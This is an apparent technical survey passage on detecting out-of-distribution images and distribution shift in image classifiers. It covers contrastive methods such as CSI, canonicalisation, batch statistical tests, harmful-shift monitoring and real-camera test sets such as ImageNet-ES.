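*CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) combines rotation prediction with contrastive learning, which trains a network by comparing images instead of labelling them. Standard contrastive learning trains the network to give similar features to two randomly altered versions of one photograph and different features to different photographs. CSI also treats rotated copies of the same photograph as different photographs.

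1. Take a batch of B photographs and turn each to 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, which gives 4B images.
2. Alter each of these twice at random by cropping, mirroring, changing colours or removing colour. There are now 8B views.
3. Compute a feature vector z for each view, and compare vectors by the cosine of the angle between them.
4. Pull together the two views that came from the same photograph at the same angle, and push all the others away.
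5. Train an additional output to predict which of the four angles each view has.

For a view with features z and its partner z₊, the loss in step 4 is

−log [exp(cos(z, z₊)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(z, z′)/τ)]

where the sum covers the partner and all the views to be pushed away, and τ is 0.5. Take a view whose cosine with its partner is 0.9, and suppose that a turned copy is the only other view. If the turned copy also has a cosine of 0.9, the loss is 0.69. If its cosine is 0, the loss drops to 0.15. Gradient descent thus drives the upright and turned versions apart.

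The basic score combines the direction and length of the features:

S(x) = −maxₘ cos(z(x), z(xₘ)) · ‖z(x)‖

where xₘ runs over the training images. Length turned out to be at least as useful as direction. When Tack and colleagues trained on one CIFAR-10 class at a time and tested on the other nine, length alone gave an average AUROC of 0.927, cosine alone 0.901 and the product 0.933. The loss compares only directions, so it doesn't require two views with different colours to have features of equal length. A photometric change might therefore still move the score, even though CSI trains on colour changes as harmless.

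The full score repeats this calculation at all four angles and adds the output of the rotation classifier, which raises the average to 0.943. It compares each rotated copy of the test image with training images rotated by the same amount. If the test image shows a sideways aeroplane, all four comparisons pair images whose angles differ by 90°. Training pushed such pairs apart, which explains the collapse on sideways aeroplanes.

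The features need not lose information about class. A linear classifier on the features CSI learned from unlabelled CIFAR-10 reached 90.2% accuracy, against 90.5% for ordinary contrastive learning. A system could use the same features to recognise an object and to notice its orientation. The false alarms occur because CSI's score merges both kinds of information into one number.

### Choosing what counts as different

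Tack and colleagues proposed a way to choose the transformation. They train an ordinary contrastive network, without teaching it to treat transformed images as different, and measure the AUROC with which its score separates transformed images from untouched ones. A high AUROC means the transformation moves images far from the training data. They then tested each transformation in both roles. Without any of these transformations, the AUROC for detecting new classes was 0.879.

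| Transformation | AUROC, transformed against ordinary | New classes, if treated as the same | New classes, if treated as different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge filter | 0.692 | 0.850 | 0.883 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.744 | 0.855 | 0.893 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.892 |
| Blanked-out patch | 0.795 | 0.843 | 0.885 |
| Shuffled patches | 0.838 | 0.731 | 0.907 |
| Rotation | 0.852 | 0.765 | 0.943 |

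The choice of role for rotation changes the result by almost 18 points. The two transformations that shift the data most are also the most useful as examples of "different", but the size of the shift is only a rough guide to usefulness. Blanking out a patch shifts the data more than noise or blur does, yet it helps less.

All the known objects in this test are upright, so rejecting a rotated one never lowers a detector's score. If detectors had to accept sideways aeroplanes, the rotation results in the right-hand column would be much worse, and the opposite instruction could easily be better.

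Training a network to ignore colour can improve its detection of new classes, although training it to ignore rotation harmed detection on these photographs. Removing random colour changes from the "same" group lowered AUROC from 0.879 to 0.788, and removing random greyscale lowered it to 0.784. Moving greyscale to the "different" group barely changed AUROC, which was 0.883.

Rotation is the wrong choice for the "different" group when images have no natural upright orientation. Tack and colleagues used a collection of textures as the ordinary data and textile images as the unfamiliar data. A rotated texture is still a plausible texture, so rotation causes no shift. CSI trained with rotation did worse than plain contrastive learning, while CSI trained with Gaussian noise did better. Steel surfaces and aerial photographs also lack a natural upright orientation, so a network cannot reliably tell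 their rotations apart, and training it to do so forces it to separate images that belong together.

The best transformation varies even among collections of everyday objects. Mohseni, Vahdat and Yadawa (2021), in *Shifting Transformation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that predicting rotation was the most effective task for CIFAR-10 and for 30 classes of ImageNet, but among the least effective for CIFAR-100, where sharpening and colour changes worked well. They used software to select from seven transformations, keeping the combination that gave the lowest classification loss on held-out ordinary images, so the selection needed no unfamiliar images. On one test with CIFAR-10, AUROC was 0.904 with all seven weighted equally and 0.931 with the software's selection and weights. Using unfamiliar images in the selection raised it only to 0.932.

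Mohseni and colleagues trained a network both to predict the transformation applied to an image and to recognize the image's original class despite it. These goals don't contradict each other because separate outputs handle them, though all the outputs share the same features. Adding the outputs that predict the original class raised the average AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.808 to 0.844 but barely changed it on CIFAR-10.

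Zhang and colleagues report weaker results for these methods on larger problems. On the unfamiliar datasets closest to CIFAR-10, rotation prediction had an AUROC of 0.927, against 0.880 for MSP. On the corresponding CIFAR-100 test it did worse than MSP, with 0.764 against 0.803, and on ImageNet the two were nearly equal, at 0.765 and 0.760. In their tests, CSI also reduced classification accuracy, from 95.1% to 91.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.3% to 61.6% on CIFAR-100. Tack and colleagues had reported a rise on CIFAR-10 from 93.0% to 94.8% for their labelled version, so the loss of accuracy may depend heavily on the training set-up.

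### What augmentation and training recipes do to a detector

Most users add a detector to a classifier that someone else trained for accuracy, and the classifier's training recipe affects the detector. RandAugment, a common recipe, applies random operations from a list that includes rotation, shear, translation and contrast changes. AugMix blends several distorted copies of each image. Zhang and colleagues tested both on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. The table shows AUROC on their full-spectrum test, with the harder unfamiliar datasets first in each cell and the easier ones second.

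| Training | Accuracy on known classes | MSP | SHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.4% | 0.608 / 0.723 | 0.612 / 0.830 |
| RandAugment | 55.6% | 0.614 / 0.721 | 0.644 / 0.767 |
| AugMix | 57.5% | 0.631 / 0.746 | 0.697 / 0.831 |

AugMix improved SHE far more than it improved MSP. RandAugment improved SHE on the harder datasets but lowered its performance by six points on the easier ones, even though classification accuracy rose. A user who judged the new classifier by accuracy alone would miss that drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training images make the network rely less on incidental features, such as fine texture, that unfamiliar images can also contain.

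The benefit also extends to unshifted images. On the standard ImageNet test, AugMix raised ASH's score on the harder datasets from 0.782 to 0.822. However, on a 200-class version, RegMixup, which trains on blends of different images, improved accuracy but lowered ASH's score from 0.824 to 0.794.

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) studied such interactions on a larger scale by testing 21 detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet with different recipes. Up to the accuracy of the original recipe, about 76%, more accurate classifiers tended to support better detection (rank correlation 0.38). Above that accuracy, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). The decline was tiny on average but varied widely between detectors. SCALE and ReAct, which both modify the features, performed much worse on the more accurate classifiers, while some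 other detectors barely declined.

The pairing of detector and training recipe explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. Krumpl and colleagues found that strong regularisation, such as training on mixed images, compresses the features and narrows the range of the largest logits. This leaves less signal for detectors that rely on unusually large activations. GRAM, which compares feature statistics across many layers with those of the training data, lost only 1.7 points on average relative to the original recipe.

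They also measured how much each detector responds to the classifier's mistakes:

| Detector | Correct against misclassified | Unfamiliar against correct | Unfamiliar against misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| GRAM | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

GRAM separates unfamiliar images from known ones equally well whether or not the classifier classifies the known ones correctly, which is ideal for finding new classes. But it is no better than chance at finding errors on familiar images. If a mild rotation causes more mistakes, these results suggest MSP is the better choice for catching them, although Krumpl and colleagues tested only new classes and artificial inputs, not rotated photographs.

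### Averaging over altered copies

A detector can also expand one test image into several altered copies. The simplest use is to average an existing score over a set G of transformations:

S̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g S(gx)

If G consists of rotations by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, a quarter turn of the input doesn't change S̄, because it only reorders the same four copies. This holds for any network and needs no retraining. CSI also uses four rotated copies, but its score does change under a quarter turn because it compares each copy with training images rotated by the same angle. Plain averaging is therefore safer for a system that must accept objects rotated by any multiple of 90°. It doesn't remove the response to a 10° tilt, which is not in G.

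Averaging over random crops and colour changes mainly reduces noise in the score. With CSI on single CIFAR-10 classes, using forty random copies per image instead of four raised AUROC from 0.922 to 0.941 but took ten times the computation. Limiting the crops to a typical size raised the forty-copy result only to 0.943. Mohseni and colleagues gained more by averaging over outputs trained on different transformations. Compared with the main output alone, this raised AUROC from 0.938 to 0.957 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.793 to 0.844 on CIFAR-100.

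A detector can check how well its outputs agree across the altered copies of an image instead of averaging them. One version counts how many copies get a different class from the original, and another measures how much the scores vary. Tack and colleagues tried the variation in feature length across random alterations and found that it worked well, but not as well as feature length itself.

Checking whether predictions agree across transformed copies of an image suits error detection, because an image near a decision boundary changes class easily. The check fails when the classifier makes the same mistake on every copy. For example, the classifier may label a handwritten 1 turned by 90° as a 7, and do the same at 85° and 95°. Agreement is also uninformative if the network is invariant to the chosen transformation, because every image, known or unknown, then passes.

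Distance-based and classifier-based scores may differ in how much they degrade when familiar and unfamiliar images are both distorted. Mohseni and colleagues applied 15 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths, to CIFAR-10 images and unfamiliar ones. The Mahalanobis distance and a method based on GRAM's statistics lost about five points of AUROC or less, while rotation prediction lost more than 14. This conflicts with the ImageNet experiment on DART, in which a single-layer Mahalanobis distance fell far below chance under the strongest distortions. The version that Mohseni and colleagues tested was tuned on examples of unfamiliar images, which may explain part of the difference.

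### Searching for the most familiar orientation

Canonicalisation tries to undo a transformation before the classifier sees the image. Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, use an OOD score as the guide. They assume that an image in its usual pose lies close to the training data and scores as familiar, and that tilting it raises the score. The best correction is then the one that lowers the score most:

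h(x) = (g*)⁻¹x, where g* = argmin_g S(g⁻¹x)

Here g is a candidate for the transformation that the image has undergone, and g⁻¹ reverses it. The user must specify in advance which transformations to consider. Of the search procedures that Lindner and colleagues compared, this one worked best overall:

1. Spread a set of candidate transformations evenly over the permitted range of angles, shears and scales.
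2. Apply the inverse of each to the image and compute the OOD score.
3. Take the best candidates and improve them by gradient descent on the score.
4. Pass the version with the lowest score to the unchanged classifier.

In the main comparisons, the whole search was limited to 60 evaluations per image, where a pass through the network counts as one and a gradient step as two. That may be too slow for a live camera.

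Of about twenty candidate scores, distances to training features did best, and logit-based scores such as energy did worse. On SI-Score, a test set that shows ImageNet objects at many angles against various backgrounds, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 48.0% of images correctly. Canonicalisation raised this to 48.3% with energy and to 60.7% with the distance to the nearest training images of the predicted class. Averaging the predictions over 16 rotations gave 54.9%.

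The search on SI-Score used 17 equally spaced angles. If these cover the full circle, neighbouring angles are more than 20° apart, so the search cannot undo a 10° tilt. Rotating the image also adds interpolation blur and empty corners, which can make a correctly straightened image look more out-of-distribution than it should. To correct mild rotation, a user would need closely spaced angles around zero and a consistent way to fill the corners.

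Some of the other search procedures found transformations with lower scores but gave lower accuracy. This can happen because an upside-down 6, for example, already looks like an ordinary 9. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that looking typical isn't enough to identify the correct pose.

### The cost of altering every image

Applying the search to every image damages those that needed no correction. The table compares canonicalisation with a network trained on transformed images. The transformed test sets combine rotation by any angle with shear and scaling. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits, and TU Berlin contains sketches. Each cell gives accuracy on the original images, then on the transformed ones.

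| Dataset | Training on transformed images | Canonicalisation of every image |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% / 98.7% | 95.1% / 89.8% |
| EMNIST | 83.2% / 82.1% | 64.4% / 56.1% |
| TU Berlin | 42.4% / 40.7% | 34.0% / 28.1% |

On the transformed images, canonicalisation beat every other method that leaves the classifier unchanged, but on the original images it did much worse than the classifier alone. The drop was largest on EMNIST, perhaps because the transformations can turn letters such as M and W, or N and Z, into each other. Augmentation is clearly better on these datasets when retraining is possible and the transformations are known.

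Lindner and colleagues reduce the damage with two checks. The search runs only if the image's score exceeds a threshold, and the classifier receives the altered version only if it scores lower than the original. These checks restored most of the lost accuracy on ordinary images and kept accuracy on transformed images far above that of the classifier without the search. Accuracy on transformed images was still lower than when every image was searched, because some scored below the threshold and skipped the search.

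If the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary images, the search can alter at most 5% of them, so accuracy on ordinary images can fall by at most five points. The benefit is also limited, because the search can correct only flagged images. When Kozyra and Reinert tested the energy score on gradually rotated CIFAR-10 photographs, it may have flagged as few as 15% of them. A detector that weak would leave most such images unchanged.

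Whether to alter every image depends on how common rotated images are. Suppose the search lowers accuracy by 4 points on ordinary images and raises it by 40 on rotated ones. It then improves overall accuracy only if more than 4/(4 + 40), or about 9%, of the images are rotated. If the checks reduce the loss to 1 point and the gain to 30, the break-even share is about 3%. Lindner and colleagues had no dataset with a realistic mixture of ordinary and rotated images, so they report results for the two groups separately.

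After canonicalisation, the OOD score is the lowest over all angles, so it stays nearly the same when a known object turns. This suits a detector meant to accept known classes. However, the search also finds the most familiar-looking version of an unfamiliar object, which can make new classes harder to reject. It resembles Yoon and colleagues' search for the alterations most likely to fool a detector. Lindner and colleagues measured classification accuracy, not the rejection of new classes, so a user who wants both should set a new threshold on scores computed after the search. The score before the search remains useful as a sign that something has moved.

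### Normal poses for each class

Canonicalisation assumes that every object has one preferred pose. RECON, a method from 2025, instead learns which poses are normal for each class and flags an image whose pose falls outside them. For example, if the tilt of horses in the training set has a mean of 0° and a standard deviation of 5°, a horse tilted by 15° is three standard deviations from the mean. The same tilt is not unusual for a frog if frogs occur equally often at every angle.

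Separating pose from class avoids the problem with the rotation part of the earlier scores. A system can accept the horse as a horse and still report that it is tilted, so one user can ignore the pose alarm while another uses it to check the camera. But the pose check depends on the predicted class being right. If the classifier classifies an upside-down 6 as a 9, the pose is normal for a 9 and the system raises no alarm.

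### Combining scores that see different shifts

No detector described so far responds to everything. Likelihood catches noise but rates faded photographs as familiar, ODIN catches fading but not noise, and rotation prediction is most sensitive to orientation. The researchers who built BROAD, a 2023 benchmark of several kinds of shift, found that detectors good at recognising new classes were inconsistent on other changes, such as corruptions and artificially generated images. They proposed to combine existing scores s₁(x), …, s_m(x) by modelling their joint distribution on ordinary images with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves:

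S(x) = −log Σ_k w_k N(s(x); m_k, C_k)

Here s(x) is the list of scores, and each bell curve N has its own weight w_k, mean m_k and covariance C_k. The ensemble flags an image if its combination of scores is unusual, even when no single score is. Unusually low scores count as well as high ones, so the ensemble can use a likelihood score that drops when contrast falls.

Combining many scores can make a mild shift harder to detect. Suppose the scores are independent and normally distributed on ordinary images, and a small rotation raises just one of them by one standard deviation. A one-sided threshold on that score, set to flag 5% of ordinary images, flags 25.9% of the rotated ones. At the same false-alarm rate, a joint normal distribution fitted to two scores flags 13.3%, and one fitted to ten flags 8.2%, because chance variation in the other nine hides the change. An ensemble is therefore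 the better choice when the fault is unknown, while a single well-chosen score gives earlier warning of a fault the user can predict. An ensemble that detects more kinds of change will also reject more kinds of altered but recognisable images.

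## Tests on batches of images

Some shifts affect every image from a camera, such as the tilt when the camera slips or the fading when its lens clouds. A system can look for such a shared change across a few hundred images, even when no single image is odd enough to flag.

### How averaging exposes a small shift

Suppose a mild shift raises the mean score by 0.2 standard deviations and leaves the spread unchanged. The AUROC for single images is then 0.56. The average score of n independent images has a standard error of 1/√n standard deviations, so the same shift moves that average by 0.2√n standard errors. The table shows how often a test flags a shifted batch if it flags 5% of unshifted ones.

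| Images in the batch | Shift in standard errors | Shifted batches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 7.4% |
| 10 | 0.6 | 15.6% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 63.9% |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | over 99.99% |

This is also why TASTE's average over a whole test set could follow the rotation of digits so closely.

The number of images needed to detect a shift is inversely proportional to the square of the change in the mean score. At small angles, the mean score rises roughly with the square of the angle, so halving the tilt quarters the change and requires 16 times as many images. If only one image in ten has shifted, the mean changes a tenth as much, and the test needs 100 times as many images.

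These figures assume that the ordinary mean is known exactly. If an engineer estimates it from 100 reference images, the mean of a shifted batch of 100 differs from it by 1.4 standard errors instead of 2.

### Two-sample tests on classifier outputs

A test of the mean can miss a change in spread. Two-sample tests compare whole distributions instead, but they lose power when each image consists of thousands of pixel values. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, therefore compared several shorter representations of each image with the raw pixels:

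- 32 numbers from principal components analysis, from a random projection, or from an autoencoder with either trained or random weights
- the classifier's full list of class probabilities
- the predicted class alone
- the output of a domain classifier, a second network that learns to tell the new images from the ordinary ones

For representations with several continuous values, they ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test on each value separately. The test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

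Z = max_z |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|

Here F_p(z) is the share of ordinary images with a value of at most z, and F_q(z) is the same share among the new images. Ten class probabilities require ten tests. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one would raise a false alarm 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction keeps the overall rate to at most 5% by dividing the 5% among the tests, so the smallest p-value must be below 0.005 to raise an alarm. The correction works however the tests depend on one another, but it makes them less sensitive.

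Testing the class probabilities worked best overall. With 100 new images, it detected 47% of all the simulated shifts on MNIST and CIFAR-10, compared with 36% for raw pixels and 22% for the predicted class alone. The domain classifier detected 21%, partly because it uses half of the images for training. The class probabilities from an existing classifier can therefore be used to detect shifts without retraining it.

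One group of shifts combined random rotation, translation and zoom at three levels. The last four columns give the detection rate using the class probabilities, for different numbers of new images.

| Level | Rotation | Translation | Zoom | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10° | 5% | 10% | 0% | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Medium | 40° | 20% | 20% | 30% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
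| Large | 90° | 40% | 40% | 30% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

The magnitudes are probably upper limits, since the transformations are random. Each rate pools 30 tests across the two datasets, three shares of altered images (10%, 50% and 100%) and five random splits of the data, so a gap of a few percentage points means little. The three transformations occur together, so the results cannot show which one the test detected.

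Rabanser and colleagues report results by the share of images changed only for all shift types combined, including noise and missing classes. With 100 new images, the tests detected 25% of shifts when a tenth of the images had changed, 53% when half had and 64% when all had. With a tenth changed, the tests needed 10,000 images to detect 66%. The calculation for averages predicts this hundredfold increase in images, although the close match may be partly luck.

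*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the benchmark's KS and kernel tests, with detection rates that differed from the originals by 3 to 5 percentage points on average.

The method also flagged MNIST's own test set as shifted, although nobody had altered it. Rabanser and colleagues traced much of the difference to the digit 6, which leans slightly further to the right in the training set. The difference did not harm the classifier. In another experiment, they photographed 100 objects on a turntable and treated images from one half of the turn as ordinary data and images from the other half as new data. The test detected the change of viewpoint, but the classifier remained accurate.

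### KS(conf) and the size of the batch

*KS(conf)* (Sun and Lampert, 2019) uses only the classifier's top probability for each image. It needs no labels and no access to the network's internals.

1. During calibration, record the confidence of many ordinary images, and estimate the share F(z) with confidence of at most z.
2. In operation, replace each new confidence z with F(z). If nothing has changed, the results spread evenly between 0 and 1.
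3. For a batch of m images, measure the largest gap between the observed cumulative distribution and an even spread.
4. Raise an alarm if the gap exceeds a threshold of about √(ln(2/α)/(2m)), where α is the chosen false-alarm rate.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.16 for batches of 100 images and 0.05 for batches of 1,000. Sun and Lampert checked target rates from 0.01% to 50% on unaltered ImageNet images, in batches of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The measured false-alarm rates were close to the targets at every batch size. A test based on the predicted classes raised far too many false alarms, probably because a batch split among 1,000 classes has too few images in each.

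They then tested five ImageNet networks on simulated camera faults: blur, noise, dead pixels, wrong exposure, flips, rotations and swapped colour channels. They changed exposure by adjusting contrast about black or white, which also darkens or brightens the image. Each cell below gives the AUROC for single images, then the smallest tested batch size at which KS(conf) flagged all 10,000 altered batches with a 1% false-alarm rate. SqueezeNet is a small network suited to mobile devices, and NASNetAlarge was the most accurate of the five.

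| Change | SqueezeNet | ResNet-50 | NASNetAlarge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 90° | 0.70 / 300 | 0.71 / 100 | 0.62 / 300 |
| Rotation by 180° | 0.71 / 100 | 0.70 / 300 | 0.62 / 300 |
| Left-right mirroring | 0.51 / over 10,000 | 0.51 / over 10,000 | 0.50 / over 10,000 |
| Red and blue swapped | 0.60 / 500 | 0.62 / 300 | 0.54 / 3,000 |
| Half contrast about black | 0.61 / 500 | 0.55 / 3,000 | 0.50 / over 10,000 |
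| Half contrast about white | 0.71 / 100 | 0.59 / 1,000 | 0.50 / over 10,000 |

Large rotations that single-image scores detect poorly become easy to detect with batches of 300 images or fewer. Mirroring remains undetected, probably because the networks learned to ignore it. The experiment includes no small rotations, so the batch size needed to detect a 10° tilt is unknown.

KS(conf) needs more images than a test designed for a particular change. For the ResNet-50 at half contrast about black, if the scores followed a normal distribution, an ideal test of the mean would need about 1,150 images, compared with 3,000 for KS(conf). But KS(conf) also detects changes that a one-sided test of the mean misses. For example, bobcats were not among the networks' training classes, but images of them raised the networks' average confidence. With batches of 1,000, KS(conf) flagged every batch of bobcats,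 while a test for low average confidence flagged none.

Sun and Lampert warn against assuming that NASNetAlarge still classifies the altered images correctly just because its confidence stays steady. When they replaced every pixel at random with black or white, the network confidently labelled the results as window screens.

The choice of test also affects how large a batch must be to detect a shift. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares methods from two monitoring packages when a ResNet-18 is switched from one collection of overhead images to another. The Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up squared gaps between two distributions instead of taking the largest gap, had high detection rates even with the smallest batches, while other methods needed more images.

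### Separating harmful shift from harmless shift

KS(conf) and the two-sample tests respond to any change they can measure, whether or not it reduces accuracy. This makes them useful for detecting that a camera has moved, but less useful for deciding whether to stop or retrain a classifier. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports a similar problem with other scores on four tabular datasets, on subjects such as hospital readmission and credit default. MSP, energy, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores all separated the old data from the new with an AUROC of at least 0.9, but any loss of accuracy stayed below the paper's threshold for harm, about 4.8 percentage points.

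Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, define harm as a rise in the classifier's error rate, or another chosen loss, beyond a tolerance ε. As true labels arrive, their method raises an alarm when

L_t > U + ε

where L_t is a lower confidence bound on the average error so far and U is an upper bound on the error for ordinary images. They tested a small convolutional network on altered MNIST digits with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Among the alterations shown, which included motion blur and zigzag lines, only translation was consistently harmful. In Kozyra and Reinert's experiment, translation was harmless, but their network averaged its features over all positions. The same shift can therefore be harmful for one classifier and harmless for another.

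Podkopaev and Ramdas also added fog to CIFAR-10 photographs. Their classifier gave each image a set of possible labels, and they counted the fog as harmful if the share of sets containing the true label dropped by five percentage points. Only the heaviest of three fog levels was consistently harmful.

*WATCH*, a newer method, tries to adapt to a mild shift before raising an alarm. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, give each labelled image a score for how badly the prediction fits its true label. They convert this score to a p-value, roughly the share of calibration images that fit at least as badly. If nothing has changed, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The method bets against this with an imaginary stake of 1, which each new image multiplies by

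1 + b(p − 0.5)

where b is −1, 0 or 1 and depends only on earlier images. While nothing has changed, the expected stake stays at 1, and the probability that it ever reaches c is at most 1/c. An alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever being false, however long the monitoring lasts. If every p-value were 0.1 and b were −1, the stake would grow by a factor of 1.4 per image and pass 100 after 14 images.

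A second test of the same kind uses the images but not their labels. When it detects a shift, a small network estimates how much more common each kind of image has become, and WATCH gives calibration images of that kind more weight. If bright images become more common, for example, WATCH compares them mostly with bright calibration images. It raises an alarm only if the predictions fit worse than expected from the reweighted calibration images.

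Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on CIFAR-10 photographs with increased brightness, using a ResNet-32. Severity and the share of altered images rose together.

| Brightness level | Unaltered images in the stream | Same betting test without adaptation | WATCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | No alarm | No alarm |
| 1 | Over 50% | Alarm | No alarm |
| 3 | 40% | Not stated | Reacts, no alarm |
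| 5 | 30% | Not stated | Alarm |

These are example runs averaged over five repetitions, so they show that WATCH can ignore a mild photometric shift, but not how reliably it does so. Two factors changed at once, so the runs also don't identify the brightness at which the shift becomes harmful. Rotation might be harder to adapt to, because reweighting works only if the calibration set already contains similar images.

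Harm, as WATCH defines it, also differs from a loss of accuracy. WATCH is used with prediction sets that can widen when images become harder, so if the new images resemble difficult calibration images, the sets may grow without triggering an alarm. An engineer who needs to keep the error rate below a limit should monitor it directly, as Podkopaev and Ramdas do.

Both methods need true labels, which can arrive late or never. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) needs fewer of them, because a model labels most images and a few true labels are used to correct the model's bias. Its image experiment covers only Gaussian noise. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) needs no labels, but its guarantee depends on assumptions about how the data change.

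For gradual geometric shifts, *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) estimates a model's accuracy instead of testing for a change. As MNIST digits were rotated through 180°, its estimate had the lowest error of the methods compared, even without labels. Requesting some labels during the rotation reduced the error further.

### Sources of misleading alarms

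A batch alarm does not identify the images responsible. Rabanser and colleagues use the domain classifier to rank images by how strongly they resemble the new data, and suggest that a person label the highest-ranked ones. If the deployed classifier gets many of these wrong, the shift is probably harmful. The ranking is useful for investigating a shift, but it is not a test for accepting individual images.

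**Class proportions.** A change in the mix of classes can trigger an alarm even when images of each class look the same as before. Suppose cats score half a standard deviation higher than dogs on average, and their share of the images rises from 50% to 70%. The overall mean then rises by 0.1 standard deviations, or about three standard errors in a batch of 1,000. When Rabanser and colleagues removed some or all images of one class, the test on class probabilities raised an alarm in 33% of runs with 500 images and 70% with 10,000. An engineer should check whether the mix of classes has changed before attributing an alarm to the camera.

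Consecutive video frames resemble one another, so they carry less information than the same number of independent images. If the scores of every pair of frames in a batch have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 frames estimate the mean score only as precisely as about 10 independent images (1000/(1 + 999 × 0.1)). If a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% treated the frames as independent, its actual rate would be about 43%.

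KS(conf) reliably flagged batches of 30 copies of one ordinary photograph, an extreme case of dependent images. This helps detect a frozen video feed, but a working camera pointed at a parked car could produce nearly the same batch. Sun and Lampert acknowledge that their test does not directly apply to dependent images and suggest a more elaborate calibration. Taking frames far apart in time reduces the dependence but delays the alarm.

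**Repeated testing.** A test with a 1% false-alarm rate that runs every hour on independent batches has a 21% chance of at least one false alarm in a day, and is almost certain to raise one within a month. Recalculating the result after every new image also makes a false alarm more likely. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the error rate of a standard bound, set at 10% for a single check, quickly rose above 10% under continuous monitoring.

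One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the checks, for example by giving check i a share of 6/(π²i²). These shares never add up to more than 1, however many checks there are, but later checks become very strict. Betting methods such as WATCH avoid this by accumulating evidence from one image to the next. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) applies a related test to the entropy of a classifier's predictions. The test needs no labels, and the paper tries it on CIFAR-10-C with only 20 to 50 clean images for calibration.

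Repeated alarms are also weaker evidence of a shift than they seem. Pullu and colleagues point out that test results are dependent when batches overlap or when separate batches are compared with the same reference set. If the reference images happen to be slightly brighter than usual, every later batch will look too dark, and a second alarm may be false for the same reason as the first.

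## Evidence from real cameras and clinics

Software produced nearly all the rotations, fades and blurs described so far by altering finished image files. A real camera fault acts earlier, while light is reaching the sensor, and later processing cannot restore detail the sensor never recorded. A detector that works well under software contrast loss might therefore behave differently when a lamp fails. Studies of rephotographed images and medical scans partly test whether detectors behave differently under real shifts, mostly photometric ones.

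### Photographs of a screen

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) built ImageNet-ES, a test set of 202,000 images. They showed 2,000 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes on a 55-inch television in a dark room and photographed the screen with a camera fixed one metre away. They captured each picture with two ceiling lamps on and off, while varying the sensor's sensitivity (ISO), the shutter speed and the aperture. The test half covers 27 manual combinations of these settings and five automatic-exposure shots, under both lighting conditions.

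Across the manual settings, ISO varies 64-fold, exposure time 250-fold and the light admitted by the aperture about tenfold. Together they change the exposure by a factor of about 160,000, and even the smallest step in one setting changes it threefold. A standard ResNet-50 classified 86.3% of the original photographs correctly. Its accuracy was 80.1% at the best manual settings, which are the only ones close to a mild shift. It was 50.2% across all manual settings and 32.2% with automatic exposure.

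Appearance was a poor guide to which settings were mild. Some images from the best settings looked so washed out that people would struggle to recognise the subject, while some from the worst settings looked clear.

### How detectors scored the recaptures

Baek and colleagues tested MSP, ODIN, ReAct, ASH and ViM, which looks for features that training images lack, on EfficientNet-B0, a small network. The detectors gave clearly different scores to the original photographs and to a set of textures. Scores for the recaptures spread across the whole range between those two groups, so accepting every recapture leads to many errors, as does rejecting every one. Baek and colleagues therefore favour defining out-of-distribution images by the model's errors, which matches the goal of flagging those errors.

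The spread of scores is a weak argument for that definition, because it shows only that these detectors fit neither rule. An engineer who wants to know that a lamp has failed can reasonably want an alarm on every recapture, and Karmacharya and colleagues count all ImageNet-ES images as out-of-distribution when they test their sparse-autoencoder detector. The accuracy figures are a better argument, because a single label for all recaptures ignores how much the classifier's accuracy varies among them. With the lamps on, ResNet-50 averaged 79.0% on the five best settings and 4.5% on the five worst.

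Under the error-based definition, MSP separated correctly classified recaptures from misclassified ones more clearly than ViM did. Across the 54 combinations of lighting and manual settings, MSP and ODIN on average scored images as less familiar as accuracy fell. Scores from ReAct, ASH and ViM followed accuracy less closely, and ViM scored images as more familiar again as accuracy approached zero. Tests on a ResNet-18 and two transformers gave a similar pattern. However, ViM was the best of the five methods at detecting new classes when used with EfficientNet-B0.

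Baek and colleagues suggest that a badly exposed image of a known object contains familiar features in unusual proportions, so ViM detects little that is new. Lost detail may also contribute, because a very badly exposed image can be nearly blank and so produce the weak activations that Müller and Hein describe.

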